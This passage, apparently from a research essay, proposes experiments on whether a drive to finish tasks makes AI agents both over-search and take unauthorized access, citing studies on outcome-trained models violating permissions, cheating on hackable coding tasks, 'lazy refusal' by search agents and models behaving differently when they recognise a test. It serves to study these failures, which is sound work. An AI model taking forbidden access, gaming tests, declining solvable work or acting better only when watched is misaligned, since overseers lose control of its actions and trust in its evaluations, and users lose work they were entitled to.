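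The length penalty must also shorten the answers noticeably, or its results will be uninformative. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with a control when they tried to restore caution by penalizing internal activity associated with harmful searches. As the control, they penalized a random pattern of activity, which restored no caution. But the random pattern never triggered the penalty in about 30,000 training queries, so the control was effectively no penalty at all and can't show whether the choice of pattern mattered.

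The search penalty also has a weakness, because it might teach the agent to recognize when a task is done. If overeager task completion causes both excess searching and unauthorized access, that could reduce unauthorized access too. Testing the agent on blocked tasks, which it can't finish, would help separate this effect from a weaker acquisition habit. Better recognition of finished tasks should leave unauthorized access on blocked tasks unchanged, while a weaker acquisition habit should reduce it.

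### Training agents to stop and report

The reverse experiment would weaken agents' tendency to finish tasks but would not train their searching directly. Researchers would train one group of agents, without a search tool, on a mix of solvable and impossible tasks. These agents would earn a reward for finishing a solvable task or for stopping at an impossible one and reporting why. A second group would train only on solvable tasks. Researchers would then test both groups for excess searching and unauthorized access on tasks that the agents can solve by permitted means.

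| Explanation | Excess searching | Unauthorized access |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Falls | Falls |
| Transfer | No change | No change |
| Separate causes | No change | No change |

The tests use solvable tasks because the training directly teaches agents to stop at impossible ones. Less excess searching or unauthorized access on impossible tasks would show only that the agents had learned what they were taught. If an agent also stops rereading documents once it has the answer to a solvable task, and leaves an accessible folder alone, the training has probably changed something more general.

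Shi and colleagues ran the training half of this experiment on math problems. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then answered "I don't know" to 85% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after training on solvable problems alone. On unanswerable factual questions, the rate rose from 9% to 99%. The effect of training on math carried over to factual questions, which gives some reason to hope that it would also carry over to searching and access.

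It slightly lowered accuracy on grade-school math, from 90% to 85%. It also didn't work for every model. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave some form of "I don't know" on only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

The 99% result on factual questions is less impressive than it looks. All the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, and the answerable tests covered only math, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Agents may well learn to decline too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a bias toward "lazy refusal" in search agents, which arises because declining is easier than doing a long search, and adjusts the reward during training to counteract it.

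Let u be the share of tasks that are impossible and s the agent's success rate on the solvable ones. If the agent can't tell which kind it faces, giving up yields an average reward of u and trying yields (1 − u) × s. Giving up is therefore better when s is below u ÷ (1 − u). When 10% of tasks are impossible, that threshold is about 0.11, so giving up is better only on very hard tasks. When half are impossible, the threshold is 1, so trying never yields a higher average reward than giving up.

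Shi and colleagues' results fit this. When unanswerable problems made up half of the training set, one model's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. Flaws in the data may have made the drop slightly larger. Only 87% of the unanswerable problems in a sample they checked were sound, so the training probably rewarded giving up on some problems that had answers.

An agent that gives up early will search less and gain less access, whether or not overeager task completion causes both behaviors. The test tasks should therefore be easy enough that every version of the agent finishes nearly all of them. Excluding the runs that ended early would work less well, because the remaining runs might be unusual in other ways.

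Missing information or contradictory instructions would be better obstacles for the impossible training tasks than locked files. An agent trained on locked files might learn to respect locks. Unauthorized access would then fall because the agent gave limits more weight, as with Shen's penalty, and not because it was less determined to finish. Training on tasks like those in *The Troy Moment* (2026), which an agent can finish only by taking a protected shortcut, would create the same problem, but they would make a good additional test afterward.

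Finally, the training should use tasks with many steps and real tools, such as a calculator or a file editor. Khursheed and colleagues trained a model on hackable coding tasks mixed with questions about following rules, including rules against gaming a test. The model answered each question in a single reply, and rewarding good answers did not reduce its cheating when it wrote code. Similarly, a model that learns to say "I don't know" to a math question might not behave differently as an agent. If neither excess searching nor unauthorized access fell, the researchers would have to show that the agents had become less persistent on hard but solvable tasks before counting the result against a common cause.

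### What else the training might change

Any further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The math copy might become less cautious, as Yang and colleagues' search models did, and take more access for that reason rather than because of a stronger disposition to finish. Giving every copy a standard set of harmful requests would show whether caution had declined in general. If it had declined equally in the math and search copies, a rise in unauthorized access in both would be weak evidence of a disposition to finish.

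Greater ability can also be mistaken for greater willingness. One way to separate the two is Shen's method of running each task both with and without permission. The untrained model made extra requests to an outside service in 68.8% of runs when it had permission and in 27.1% when it didn't. After training on the task reward, those figures were 100% and 75.0%. The trained model therefore used the service more often even when allowed to, but violations rose from about two-fifths of the permitted rate to three-quarters of it, so greater use alone does not explain the increase.

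Every copy must be tested with the same wording. In the paired test by Qu and colleagues, omitting the limits raised one model's overreach by 17 points, more than the 11-point gap the four-copy experiment is meant to detect.

The timing of a test can also mislead. Khursheed and colleagues trained some models to follow a written set of rules, then rewarded them for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. After 60 steps, these models answered 60% of such requests harmfully, compared with 82% for a model without the rules, but by step 120 the rates were about the same. Testing only up to step 60 would have made the rules' protection seem lasting. Researchers should test all the copies at several points in training, and compare them only where the intended changes in searching or persistence are of similar size.

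Some copies may also be better at recognizing a test, and behave better for that reason. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that before further training, one model labeled nearly every test scenario an evaluation. That share fell sharply after training on synthetic documents and examples, then rose again after reinforcement learning. The imitation copy might therefore take more access than the math copy only because it is less likely to suspect a test. Researchers could ask each copy after a run whether it thought the task was a test, but the question itself may raise suspicion, so only the differences between copies would be informative. Making the tasks resemble ordinary work would reduce the problem in every copy.

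Results from small models might not hold for the largest ones. Shen's main experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters. Shen notes that nobody has tested whether the effect of outcome training on violations grows with model size. A developer, which would already have the untrained version and the training tasks, could repeat the four-copy comparison on a larger model before release. Its main added expense would be training the math and imitation copies.
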